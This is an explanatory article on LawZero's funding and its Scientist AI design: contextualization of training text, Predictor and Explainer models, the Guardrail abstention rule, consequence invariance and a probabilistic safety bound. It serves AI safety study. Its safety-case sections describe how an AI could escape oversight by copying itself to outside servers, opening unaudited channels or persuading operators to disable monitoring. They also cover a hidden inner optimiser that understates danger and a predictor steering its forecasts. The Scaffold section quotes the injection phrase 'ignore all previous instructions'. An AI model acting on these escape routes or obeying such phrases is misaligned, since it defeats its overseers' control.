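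LawZero calls the Canadian infrastructure "sovereign". Canadian companies would run it on Canadian soil, which would make it harder for a foreign supplier to cut LawZero off or for a foreign court to demand its data. But according to Mondaq, a panel at All In concluded that data stored in Canada can still fall under another country's laws if the company managing it does, and that real control covers both the hardware and its governance. Having Hypertec and 5C, which are Canadian, run the infrastructure would address part of that concern. The chips would be harder to replace, because almost any large cluster depends on American designs. If LawZero buys NVIDIA's, it will still rely on an American company for spare parts and software, and on the American government to keep allowing exports.

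The Berlin office is LawZero's first planned expansion outside Canada. LawZero has not given an opening date, named a director or said how many people will work there. If a researcher in Berlin costs €200,000 a year including overheads, the German contribution of €100 million would employ 100 people for five years, more than twice LawZero's whole staff in July 2026. So either Berlin will become a major laboratory, or a good part of the German money will go to computing.

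An office in Berlin would also put LawZero inside the European Union, close to regulators who are writing rules for advanced AI, and would let it recruit Europeans who don't want to move to Montréal. But the office would split the research team across six time zones while its members still have to agree on how the parts of Scientist AI should fit together.

### How much computing half the money would buy

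LawZero has said that the vast majority of its spending goes on computing. The following example assumes a smaller share, with half of C$300 million going to chips and the rest to people, offices and other expenses.

AI developers mostly train models on graphics processing units, or GPUs. They pay for rented GPUs by the hour and measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it needs. The example rests on five assumptions:

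- The governments pay the full C$300 million, and LawZero spends C$150 million of it on computing.
- A Canadian dollar is worth US$0.72.
- LawZero rents NVIDIA's H100, a widely used training chip, at US$2.50 an hour.
- An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training.
- Real training reaches 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

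The calculation then takes three steps:

C$150 million × 0.72 = US$108 million

US$108 million ÷ US$2.50 per GPU-hour = 43.2 million GPU-hours

43.2 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This equals about 1,600 chips running continuously for three years. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model Grok 4. As of September 2025, that was the largest published estimate for a single model. Half of the government money would buy about an eighth of the computing used to train Grok 4.

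With other assumptions about price and efficiency, the same budget would still buy far less than Grok 4's total. It would buy about a quarter of that total at US$1.50 an hour and 50% efficiency, and about 6% at US$4 an hour and 30% efficiency. To match Grok 4 under the original assumptions, LawZero would need about US$870 million (C$1.2 billion), four times the full commitment. A company that owns its chips and data centres would pay less than the rental price, and so might LawZero once its Canadian infrastructure was running.

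The money would not allow LawZero to train a frontier model from scratch, even by the standard of 2025, and companies have kept enlarging their training runs since. This matters because Bengio wants a guardrail at least as capable as the agent it monitors. But 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations is roughly three times Epoch AI's estimate for training OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, so LawZero could test its method on large models.

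Comparing numbers of operations is a poor way to predict how capable Scientist AI would be. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing, so a model trained in 2026 with as much computing as GPT-4 should perform much better than GPT-4. LawZero could also save most of the cost of training by adapting a model that another developer had already released. However, its method may need additional computing, and nobody has measured how much at that scale.

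The example is too generous in two respects. It puts the whole computing budget into one successful run, whereas research teams use a large share of theirs on small experiments and failed attempts. It also leaves out the cost of operating the finished system, which would grow with the number of agents it monitored because a guardrail has to process every action it checks.

If Germany's half has to stay in Germany, spending C$150 million on computing in Canada would use up the entire Canadian contribution and leave nothing for the 360 jobs. LawZero would then have to buy some of its computing in Germany, spend less on computing, or find other donors for its Canadian staff.

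### Independence from the people who pay

LawZero's claim to be insulated from market and government pressures was easier to defend when its money came from several foundations. The governments' C$300 million is about six times the US$35 million that LawZero had reported raising by August 2025. If the governments pay in full and no other large donor contributes, they will have provided about 86% of the disclosed total.

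A government that funds LawZero would not necessarily control it. Governments pay for most university research without choosing its conclusions, and neither Canada nor Germany has said it will take shares in LawZero or a seat on its board. Having two funders is also safer than having one, since LawZero would survive the loss of either if it had spent carefully. A signed agreement over several years might even give its researchers more freedom than annual appeals to philanthropists.

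The ministers, however, have said they want more than research results. Solomon expects AI built "on Canadian terms". Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, spoke of domestic capacity and good jobs, and Wildberger of technological sovereignty. LawZero has committed to developing AI as a global public good. These aims are compatible while LawZero is hiring and building infrastructure, but they could conflict if it develops a method that works. The safest course might be to give the method immediately to every leading laboratory, including those in the United States and China, while a government seeking an advantage for its own industry might prefer to withhold it. Bengio echoed his funders in the announcement, saying their support would improve "both nations' technological sovereignty".

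The governments that promised money to LawZero also back Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha, and Canada was discussing further funding for Cohere in September, Mondaq reported. Cohere develops the kind of models that a guardrail would have to monitor. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, complained at All In that some companies used talk of extinction to justify regulation that would keep out competitors. Bengio has publicly warned of the risk of extinction. If LawZero found a serious danger in one of Cohere's models, publishing the finding would embarrass LawZero's two largest funders. An agreement guaranteeing LawZero the right to publish without their approval would offer it protection.

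NVIDIA's interests differ from those of the governments. It sells chips to the laboratories whose race Bengio criticises, and it earns more when they train larger models. A safety method that needs a great deal of computing does not threaten that business, and demand for chips might even rise if LawZero made AI more trustworthy. NVIDIA's interests would conflict with LawZero's if the research showed that companies should stop enlarging their models for a time. The influence NVIDIA could then have depends on how much of LawZero's computing it supplies, which neither organisation has disclosed. A donor has little control over research after making a single gift, but the hope of another may make the recipient cautious.

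Private donors can have commercial ties too. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, which might use the guardrail. He has also funded research into the dangers of AI for years, and there is no sign that his investment has affected LawZero's work.

LawZero did not address any of this when it announced the government and NVIDIA support. The closest it has come to an answer is the duty to guard its mission, which it gave its board and advisory council in January 2026. The board could carry out that duty by refusing money with unacceptable conditions. But board members also had to help with fundraising, so they might have to turn down a grant they had sought themselves.

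LawZero could make its independence much easier to judge by publishing the main terms of its agreements with Canada, Germany and NVIDIA. Readers would need to know who may use the results, whether a funder can delay publication, and when a funder can stop paying. The agreements with the two governments may still be under negotiation, so LawZero could ask for the right to disclose those terms before it signs.

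## Specifying the system, from raw text to a released answer

LawZero wants computing power to train Scientist AI, whose design Bengio's team has already revised once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, February 2025) divided the system into a world model that generates theories to explain observations and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) kept the aim but rearranged the parts. The new design rewrites raw text, estimates probabilities from it, and checks each estimate before releasing it.

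### The design of February 2025

A theory, in the first design, is a causal model: a set of statements about the world and an account of which ones cause which. The world model weights each theory by how well it accounts for the data and how simple it is:

weight of a theory ∝ prior probability of the theory × probability of the data if the theory is true

A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. Suppose each extra bit halves that probability. In the earlier example, two theories fit the data equally well. If the one that gives the drug a 10% chance of working is three bits longer than the one that gives it 90%, the shorter theory gets eight times the weight. The inference machine then reports (8 × 90% + 1 × 10%) ÷ 9, or about 81%, instead of 50%. Using the shorter theory alone would have given 90% and understated the uncertainty.

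Answering a real question would require averaging over more theories than any computer could list, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate the average. It can train on examples that the world model generates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares this with the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although playing well takes a large neural network. The program AlphaGo surpassed human players by learning from games generated from the rules, instead of only imitating human games. If the same approach worked for the real world, a modest amount of real data would be enough to find good theories, and the rest of the training would need only computing power.

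Go is an easier case because its rules are known in advance. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledged that this approach had generally been less successful where a system also had to learn the rules. They planned to build on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce candidate theories in proportion to their weight instead of settling on one. Researchers had tried GFlowNets only on short, specialised theories, which a neural network much smaller than a frontier model could generate.

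### What the 2026 version changed

| | February 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parts | A world model generates weighted theories, and an inference machine answers questions from them | A Predictor estimates probabilities, and an Explainer proposes statements for it to evaluate |
| Treatment of text | A general principle: whether a statement is true differs from whether someone made it | A requirement: every record in the dataset is marked as an observed fact or as something that someone said |
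| When to withhold an answer | The probability of harm exceeds a threshold | Releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm too much, compared with withholding it |
| Starting point | An existing model for a short-term guardrail; training from scratch for the long-term system | Training from scratch, with existing models used only for comparison experiments |

In the first design, answers depended on the theories and weights that the world model supplied. In the second, the Explainer only proposes statements worth considering, and the Predictor assigns all the probabilities. LawZero's *Research* page describes this as a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator". A bad proposal wastes computing time, but being proposed doesn't make a statement more credible. Omitting the relevant hypothesis can do more damage, because an average taken without it may be badly wrong. Causal theories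 still define the probabilities that the Predictor should reach, but no component has to write out a complete theory.

Training the Predictor from scratch is expensive, but Bengio and colleagues require it to learn only from rewritten data. Existing language models were not trained this way, so the team cannot adapt another developer's model to save on computing.

### Contextualization: from a claim to a record

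Suppose the *Courier*, a newspaper in the invented town of Milltown, prints this sentence: "Milltown's tap water contains more lead than the law allows."

A developer training a language model would use the sentence as it stands. The model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so training on the article makes "lead" a more likely continuation of "Milltown's tap water contains more". The training is the same whether the water is contaminated or the reporter misread a table.

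Contextualization turns the sentence into a record such as "The *Courier* stated on 4 May 2026 that Milltown's tap water contains more lead than the law allows." This record is true even if the water is clean. The claim that the water contains too much lead becomes a latent variable, a statement whose truth nobody has observed and the system has to infer.

Bengio and colleagues allow two kinds of record, factual observations and communication acts. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named person or organisation said something, along with the source, venue and time. Anything that does not clearly qualify as a factual observation becomes a communication act, so most of what people write enters the data only as evidence of what they said.

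One example is a page where the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The society did publish this, so the record that it made the claim is accurate. The claim itself should get a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

Some text, such as "Hello!" or "Red is the best color", makes no claim about the world. It can still enter the dataset as something that somebody said, so the Predictor can learn from greetings and opinions without learning to produce them.

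The published examples leave the boundary between factual statements and communication acts unclear. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, and Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun". Scientists inferred both from many observations, and neither is a measured value, a program's output or a mathematical proof. Yet Bengio and colleagues also want published scientific theories to count as communication acts, so that the Predictor can give some weight to theories that compete with the current consensus. The choice matters because training treats factual statements as true. If Milltown's council publishes a lead reading, the system has to treat it either as a measurement or as a claim by the council.

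Software would have to make that choice for far more text than people could read. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no finished algorithm. An existing language model would be an obvious tool, but it might mistake a press release for a laboratory report. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors and recommend checking the data for suspicious observations. Where mistakes would be dangerous, they want the system to express more uncertainty or withhold its answer.

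### The Predictor: from records to a probability

The Predictor takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns a number between 0 and 1, written *Q*(*y* | *x*). In an example from LawZero, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but of which word comes next in a text. If people mostly write about Montreal's weather when it is bad, "rain" may be a likely next word even though most days are dry.

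The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior,

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

Here *P*₀ is the prior, which gives the probabilities before any data, and *D*ₙ is the dataset of *n* records. The training objective is zero when *Q* equals *P*ₙ for every query and positive otherwise. It does not depend on any effects the answers would have after their release, a requirement called consequence invariance.

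The *Courier*'s article shows how the Predictor should get from a report to the truth of a claim. Suppose that one town in ten has illegal lead levels. Suppose also that the *Courier* would print its sentence with probability 0.6 if the water were contaminated and 0.05 if it were not. Given the article, the probability of contamination is

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57.

A second, equally reliable newspaper that had investigated independently would raise this to about 0.94. If it had copied the *Courier*, the figure would stay at 0.57. A language model's training objective is the same in both cases, because the model has to predict the words of both articles. A capable model may still learn a good deal about which sources are reliable, but this first stage does not train it to report how likely a claim is to be true.

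The Predictor's training also leaves out the later stage that rewards language models for answers people like. If a resident adds "I believe the water is safe" to a question, those words are one more communication act, and they should change the answer only to the extent that the resident's opinion is evidence about the water.

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the type of model, whatever effects those answers may have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are misleading or the prior is poor. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which would make it harder for any hidden strategy to extend over several answers.

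Bengio and colleagues argue that rewriting the data should not make the Predictor less capable than a language model, because contextualization adds information about the source and removes nothing. In principle, the Predictor could reproduce a language model's output. A programmer could find the probability that the next word is "lead" by querying the Predictor on the statement that the text's continuation begins with "lead". Bengio and colleagues have not tested whether current training methods would achieve this.

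### The Explainer: reasoning through unobserved statements

The Predictor can answer in a single step, which Bengio and colleagues compare to System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. For a harder question, a second trained model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that may help answer it, a process that resembles Kahneman's slow, deliberate System 2. The Explainer can also propose how the statements depend on one another.

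Suppose a resident wants to know whether Milltown will replace its water pipes within five years. The Explainer proposes the statement that the water contains illegal levels of lead. The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.57. It also estimates a 0.7 chance of new pipes if the statement is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false. The answer is the weighted average:

0.57 × 0.7 + 0.43 × 0.1 ≈ 0.44.

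With 30 statements, each either true or false, there would be more than a billion combinations to add up. The system therefore samples truth values from the Predictor and averages over the samples, a technique known as the Monte Carlo method.

The system can show users the statements behind such an answer. For a mathematical conjecture, they might form a sketch of a proof, with a probability for each step. Many language models also write out their reasoning, but developers often reward them for a correct final answer, so the written steps may not have produced it. Scientist AI uses the probabilities of the stated steps in calculating its answer. A resident who doubted the 0.44 could see that it depended heavily on the lead claim and look for better evidence about the water.

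During training, whenever a record states that someone made a claim, the Explainer must also include the claim itself among the statements it proposes. To explain the *Courier*'s article, the Predictor then has to assign a probability that the water is contaminated. Training adjusts that probability according to how well it helps explain the article and the other data. Without this requirement, the Predictor could learn what newspapers tend to print but not how to judge whether they are right.

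### The Scaffold: from a probability to an answer

Ordinary code, called the Scaffold, selects which queries to send to the Predictor and which answers to release. Developers of language models instead train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, and often add classifiers to detect harmful output. An auditor could read the Scaffold's rules directly, but the probabilities they use would still come from a neural network.

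The Scaffold may also use tools such as a search engine. Every document it retrieves must be contextualized before it reaches the Predictor. If a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the Predictor receives a record that somebody wrote them. Such text is a familiar way to manipulate language models, because developers train them to follow instructions. LawZero expects contextualization to make this trick less effective, but acknowledges that the subject needs more study. An attacker could also target the contextualization software itself.

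The Scaffold also has to allow for performative prediction before it releases a number, since a forecast may change the event it predicts. Suppose Milltown's shops have a 20% chance of selling out of bottled water if the published forecast is zero, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the real chance by 0.6 points. A forecast *q* will be correct after its release only if *q* = 0.2 + 0.6*q*, which gives *q* = 0.5. Bengio and colleagues write the general condition as

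*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*)),

where "do" marks an action whose effects the Predictor has to take into account.

This equation can have several solutions. For example, a forecast that a bank's customers will stay calm and a forecast that they will panic might each come true if people believed it. The Scaffold may then choose the less harmful forecast, using criteria that its designers have written down and auditors can check. The equation may also have no solution. If the council brings in extra water whenever the forecast exceeds 50%, a forecast above 50% may prevent the shortage and a lower one may allow it. The Scaffold would then release the number that comes closest to satisfying the equation.

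### The Guardrail rule

Designers have to define a harmful event in advance. For each answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of that event if the Scaffold releases the answer and if it abstains, meaning that it releases nothing. The Scaffold withholds the answer when

logit *Q*(harm | release) − logit *Q*(harm | abstain) ≥ *α*.

The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and *α* is a threshold that the designers choose.

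If the probability of harm is 0.002 on release and 0.001 on abstention, the logits are about −6.21 and −6.91, a difference of about 0.69. The Scaffold therefore withholds the answer if *α* = 0.5 and releases it if *α* = 1. It withholds any answer that multiplies the odds of harm, relative to abstaining, by about 1.65 or more at *α* = 0.5, or about 2.72 or more at *α* = 1.

LawZero illustrates the rule with a user who submits the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the method a 55% chance of working. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause an event the designers have marked as harmful. The Scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of the 55% figure.

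LawZero's example omits the chance of harm if the system abstains, which can change the result. If that chance is 1%, the difference in logits is about 3.75 and either threshold blocks the answer. If it is already 25% because the user would probably find the method elsewhere, the difference falls to about 0.25, and the system would release the answer under either threshold despite a 30% chance of harm. The simpler rule from 2025 would withhold the answer in both cases with any threshold below 30%. Designers could use the two rules together so that a high existing risk would not become a reason to answer.

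The new rule can also be too strict, because raising the chance of harm from one in a billion to two in a billion produces the same difference of 0.69. Bengio and colleagues set a minimum probability to keep the logits finite, which also helps with this problem. If the minimum were one in a million, both chances would be raised to one in a million and the difference would be zero.

Withholding an answer can be dangerous. If a parent in Milltown asks whether the tap water is safe, a warning may prevent illness. The rule handles this case well, provided the Predictor estimates a lower risk if the warning is released. It works less well when the Guardrail monitors an agent that cannot do nothing. If a self-driving car is heading towards a child and the Guardrail blocks a left turn, the car must still do something else. If the Guardrail compares turning only with not turning, it could approve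 a dangerous turn because driving straight on is almost as dangerous, even though braking would be safer than both.

Bengio and colleagues therefore limit the rule to settings where withholding is the cautious choice and nothing happens by default. Other settings need their own analysis of the threshold, and an agent needs a safe action to fall back on. Braking might work for the car, but a safe default is harder to name for an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new computer system.

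Many individually acceptable answers can also add up to a serious risk. Suppose ten answers each raise the logit of harm by 0.4, which is below both thresholds. If their effects add, together they would raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to about 0.05. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit on the total risk from all of a system's answers. One way to enforce it would be a risk budget that each release partly uses up, but they leave the details to future work.

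### Objections to the claim of accuracy

The Guardrail and the answers it checks depend on the Predictor's probabilities. Bengio and colleagues argue that these probabilities would become accurate with enough data and computing power, and respond to several objections.

Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, verified facts are scarce and most text consists of claims. A Predictor trained on few observed facts about history or politics might not learn what it means for a statement in those fields to be true. It could treat "X is true" as equivalent to "most people say X".

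Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's requirement gives the Predictor practice in every field, because the Predictor has to estimate the truth of each claim it reads. They also expect facts to explain the data better than opinions do. If a compound is poisonous, that one fact can account for a laboratory's measurements, a doctor's report and a warning label in another language. A theory without the fact would have to explain each separately, which would make it longer and less probable.

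This argument is persuasive where the truth has influenced what people write. It is weaker for a popular myth that nobody has been able to check, since "people believe X" may explain the texts just as well as "X is true". Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to be uncertain in such cases, but it is doubtful whether the Predictor will have learned to distinguish truth from common belief, as this requires.

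They present both parts of this reply as assumptions to test in any working system: that theories containing facts will come to dominate, and that the Predictor will understand statements as people intend them. Researchers could compare its answers to "X is true" and "the author wrote X", or check whether its answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates the statement. They could also look for contradictions and test it on subjects where the training data contained claims but few observed facts.

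Another objection is that contextualization appears to force LawZero to decide whether claims like "torture is wrong" can be true or false. Philosophers disagree about this, and some think such claims only express attitudes. Bengio and colleagues answer that LawZero can record "A said 'torture is wrong'", which is true or false on any philosophical view. They limit their accuracy argument to claims with a definite truth value, and they do not guarantee that Scientist AI would find moral truths even if those exist.

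The reply settles how to store the sentence but leaves open whether the sentence makes a claim about the world. If it does, the Explainer would have to propose its truth as a latent variable. The contextualization software would need a way to decide, and in disputed cases any choice would favour one philosophical view. Designers face a related difficulty when they define harm for the Guardrail. "At least one person dies" is much easier to judge true or false than "the answer does something wrong", but it leaves out many harms that people care about. Bengio and colleagues hope that the Predictor can allow for several readings of a definition, so that an answer that is dangerous on one plausible reading is less likely to pass.

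The most technical objection is that nobody can calculate the Bayesian posterior exactly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of wet grass. It is fairly easy to estimate how likely grass is to be wet if it has rained, but working out from wet grass whether it has rained means considering every other cause, such as snow or a sprinkler, and all their combinations. For questions about the whole world, there are far too many combinations for any computer to consider.

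Bengio and colleagues accept this and aim for an approximation that improves with more computing power. They focus on the most dangerous kind of error, in which the Predictor reports a high probability that the posterior does not support, such as more than 95% when the correct posterior is below 90%. They prove that the share of queries with such errors shrinks towards zero during training. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the queries it will receive. That assumption already implies that large errors become rare, so the proof adds little to it. Whether training a real neural network would have this result remains to be tested.

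Even if it does, rare queries could still produce confident errors, and a request for help with an unfamiliar weapon may be one. Bengio and colleagues recommend wider safety margins and abstention when uncertainty is large. If designers want the posterior probability of some event to be below 10%, and the Predictor's error is at most two percentage points, they should require its estimate to be below 8%. To set such a margin, they would need to know how large the error might be. Bengio and colleagues propose developing a separate estimator of the Predictor's error in judging harm as future work.

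## Arguing that the system would be safe

A Predictor whose probabilities are nearly always right could still be dangerous if its few errors all helped cause the same harm. LawZero published a safety case on 2 July 2026 to address this worry. In its announcement, LawZero claimed that under clearly stated conditions the chance of training a dangerous system is "extremely small". Bengio and colleagues prove that this chance cannot exceed the product of two factors. They argue that the product is small, but they have not measured either factor.

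The safety case builds on the Predictor's honesty. "If we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety," Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI. In the introduction posted on 2 July, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the Predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. In a version dated 14 July, they changed this to "is given no stake". The new wording describes what developers do during training, and the safety case has to establish that the trained Predictor has no stake as a result.

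### Consequence invariance

Suppose a club pays one of its footballers for accurate forecasts of its matches. Before an even match he could honestly give a 50% chance of defeat. He could also announce a 99% chance of defeat and then play badly enough to make that figure correct. Under the logarithmic score used earlier for the rain forecaster, the honest forecast earns ln 0.5, or about −0.69. Forecasting defeat and causing it earns an average of

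0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ −0.06,

which is a much better score. Both forecasts are accurate, but the club is paying him to make its matches predictable.

The club could instead grade him only on matches that ended before he joined. He can't change those results, so he can improve his score only by learning how football works. The club can still ask him how likely the team would be to lose if he played badly, and compare his answer with what the old matches imply. Consequence invariance is meant to put the Predictor in the same position.

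The requirement forbids any training signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning that rewards the Predictor for later events, including a user's approval. It also stops developers from choosing among the versions of a network saved during training by how accurate their forecasts proved after deployment, because they might select a version that made its forecasts come true. Developers have to compare versions on the fixed training data instead. Fornasiere and colleagues also exclude training objectives that optimise for expected future performance, as a system does when it plans ahead.

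The Predictor may still be asked about consequences, and the Guardrail could not work without such questions. Training may penalise the Predictor for misjudging the probability that someone will be injured if the Scaffold releases a certain answer. The penalty must depend on how far the estimate is from the Bayesian posterior, not on whether releasing the answer would in fact injure someone. Developers may also record the effects of released answers and add them, in contextualized form, to a larger dataset for a later training run.

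Bengio and colleagues suggest that one way to build this is to split the training objective in two. One part is for learning explanations from past data, and the other is for applying those explanations to the future. The software prevents errors about the future from changing the explanations. They have not yet analysed whether this is enough to meet the formal version of their requirement.

LawZero as an organisation may find the rule hard to follow. If a deployed version contributed to an accident, the staff would surely withdraw it, and replacing it with a version that caused fewer accidents would be selection by consequences. A few such decisions carry far less information than the millions of updates in reinforcement learning, so the effect might be small, though not zero.

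The formal version concerns ways of reshuffling future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. If σ is a reshuffling of this kind, a consequence-invariant Predictor satisfies

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every query. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has this property. They ask for a matching symmetry in the training process, though not in a half-trained Predictor, whose errors will rarely be so even.

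One of their examples has a counter that moves left or right along a number line. If the Predictor releases a forecast of a 70% chance of a move to the right, that becomes the real chance. The same is true of any forecast between 25% and 75%, so accuracy alone does not favor one over another. A Predictor with a preference for +5 could therefore forecast 75% whenever the counter was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. Consequence invariance rules this out. Left and right are mirror images in this example, so a Predictor that forecasts 75% at +3 must forecast 25% at −3, but steering towards +5 would require 75% at both.

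Steering towards zero passes the test, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They say the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world contains and the Predictor's language can express, but they do not analyse this. An outside auditor would also struggle to confirm the property from a Predictor's answers alone.

### Three premises

Consequence invariance removes one way for a Predictor to become dangerous. But training involves a lot of chance and could produce a dangerous network by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue from three premises that this is very unlikely.

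*Serious harm takes many coordinated false answers.* To escape human oversight, for example, the system might copy itself to an outside server, set up communication channels that nobody audits, or persuade its operators to turn off monitoring. The Guardrail checks each step, so the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly, and its other answers would have to be consistent with the same false account. Bengio and colleagues also include harms that need very large errors instead of many.

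This premise limits the argument to certain harms. The argument does not cover, for example, a single moderately wrong answer about a laboratory procedure, which could kill someone.

*Predictors that give such answers are rare at every level of training loss.* The loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the Bayesian posterior. Two Predictors may have the same loss even though one is slightly wrong about rainfall, chess and the price of wheat, while the other underestimates the danger on every query that matters for an escape. Bengio and colleagues expect harmful patterns of error to be a tiny fraction of all the patterns that give the same loss.

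*Training does not concentrate on dangerous Predictors.* Training very strongly favours low loss, as it is meant to. The premise is that among Predictors with about the same loss, it does not favour the dangerous ones by much. Without a signal about consequences, training could strongly favour them only if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to.

### The bound and its two factors

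To turn the premises into a theorem, Bengio and colleagues first define a Predictor as dangerous if the whole deployment raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than *A*_safe, the designers' limit on total risk. They measure this increase against releasing nothing. If the chance of harm is 0.1% when the system releases nothing and 0.3% when it operates behind its Guardrail, the log-odds rise by about 1.1. The Predictor is then dangerous if *A*_safe is 1 and acceptable if it is 1.5.

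The theorem sorts Predictors into narrow bands of loss and states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within any band.

With invented values of R_shell = 10⁻⁹ and C_bad = 10³, the probability is at most their product, 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. If C_bad is instead 10⁹, the product is 1, and the bound rules nothing out because every probability is at most 1. The theorem allows this case, since it requires only that C_bad be finite.

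The proof is short. Suppose training ends in band A 90% of the time and in band B 10% of the time. Before training, the dangerous fraction is 10⁻⁹ in A and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in B. If training multiplies each by no more than 1,000, the overall probability is at most

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ = 9.2 × 10⁻⁷,

which is below one in a million. The general proof does the same sum for any number of bands. All the difficulty lies in showing that the factors are small.

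Nobody appears to have measured either one, and Bengio and colleagues write that neither can be computed directly in practice. R_shell is particularly hard to estimate at low loss. A network with random settings almost never predicts well, so researchers cannot estimate what fraction of accurate Predictors is dangerous by generating random networks and keeping the accurate ones.

The theorem also defines danger according to the Bayesian posterior, so a Predictor could count as safe and still cause harm if the training data contain too little evidence about some hazard. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate question that their theorems do not settle.

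They also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and the system then becomes as safe as a Guardrail that uses the posterior itself. This result requires no assumption about C_bad, but it gives no guarantee for a Predictor whose training stopped early, as all real training does. Both this result and the main argument assume that a Guardrail with ideal probabilities would keep the total risk below *A*_safe. The main argument needs this assumption because Predictors close to an unsafe ideal would probably be unsafe too.

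LawZero concluded from the paper that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The argument is that coordinated deception would make the Predictor less accurate, so training for accuracy works against such deception. A trade-off between safety and usefulness remains, because a cautious Guardrail withholds answers that people want.

### How rare dangerous Predictors might be

Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is serious mental illness in 100 users who were healthy at the start, and the Guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 messages for each user. If 1% of Predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

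Errors in a neural network are rarely independent, because the same settings produce every answer. If a Predictor had learned to treat flattering messages as harmless, that one flaw could cause all 10,000 errors, and the fraction might be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence. The example shows how small R_shell could be but gives no evidence of its actual size.

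An appendix gives a geometric argument. A Predictor's errors can be pictured as an arrow with one coordinate for each independent way of being wrong. At a given loss the arrow has a fixed length but may point in any direction. Suppose harm occurs only if at least a share *v* of the arrow's squared length lies in the few coordinates that matter for it. If there are *d* coordinates and a fraction *r* of them matter, the dangerous fraction is at most

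exp{−(*d*/2) × [*v* ln(*v*/*r*) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *r*))]},

provided that *v* is greater than *r*.

With 1,000 coordinates, of which 10 matter, *r* is 1%. If harm requires a share of 10%, the dangerous fraction is below about 4 × 10⁻³². If a share of 2% is enough, the bound rises to 14%. A real Predictor would have far more coordinates, which strengthens the bound, but the result still depends on how concentrated the errors have to be to cause harm.

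The formula also treats all directions as equally likely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful errors could be far more common than the formula implies if they lay along "flat" directions, where a network can change a great deal with little effect on its loss. They expect training on safety questions to make such errors affect the loss, which is plausible for errors that the questions cover.

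### A hidden optimiser inside the network

An inner optimiser is a part of a trained network that searches for ways to reach a goal, although nobody designed it to. A Predictor has to forecast what people and AI agents will do, so it will probably need some planning machinery. If training attached a goal to that machinery, the Predictor could answer almost every question honestly and understate the danger only when that served the goal.

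Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors makes no difference. An inner optimiser would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of false safety judgements, and they argue that this pattern is rare in every loss band. They also require training to give real weight to the Guardrail's questions, so that false answers to them raise the loss.

This reply leaves open how easily training could produce such a pattern. A single planning mechanism could generate thousands of coordinated errors, and training might favour it because planning helps with prediction. Bengio and colleagues allow for something like this when they list capability and coherence among the ordinary features that could lead training to favour dangerous Predictors by accident. C_bad would then depend on how often a useful planning mechanism comes with a harmful goal, which nobody knows.

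Training also uses only a sample of the possible queries, whereas the loss in the theorem is an average over all of them. A Predictor that gave false answers only when a query mentioned a date absent from training would receive the same updates as an honest Predictor. The theorem covers such Predictors only by assuming that they are rare and that training does not make them much more common.

### Knowledge that the Predictor does not put into words

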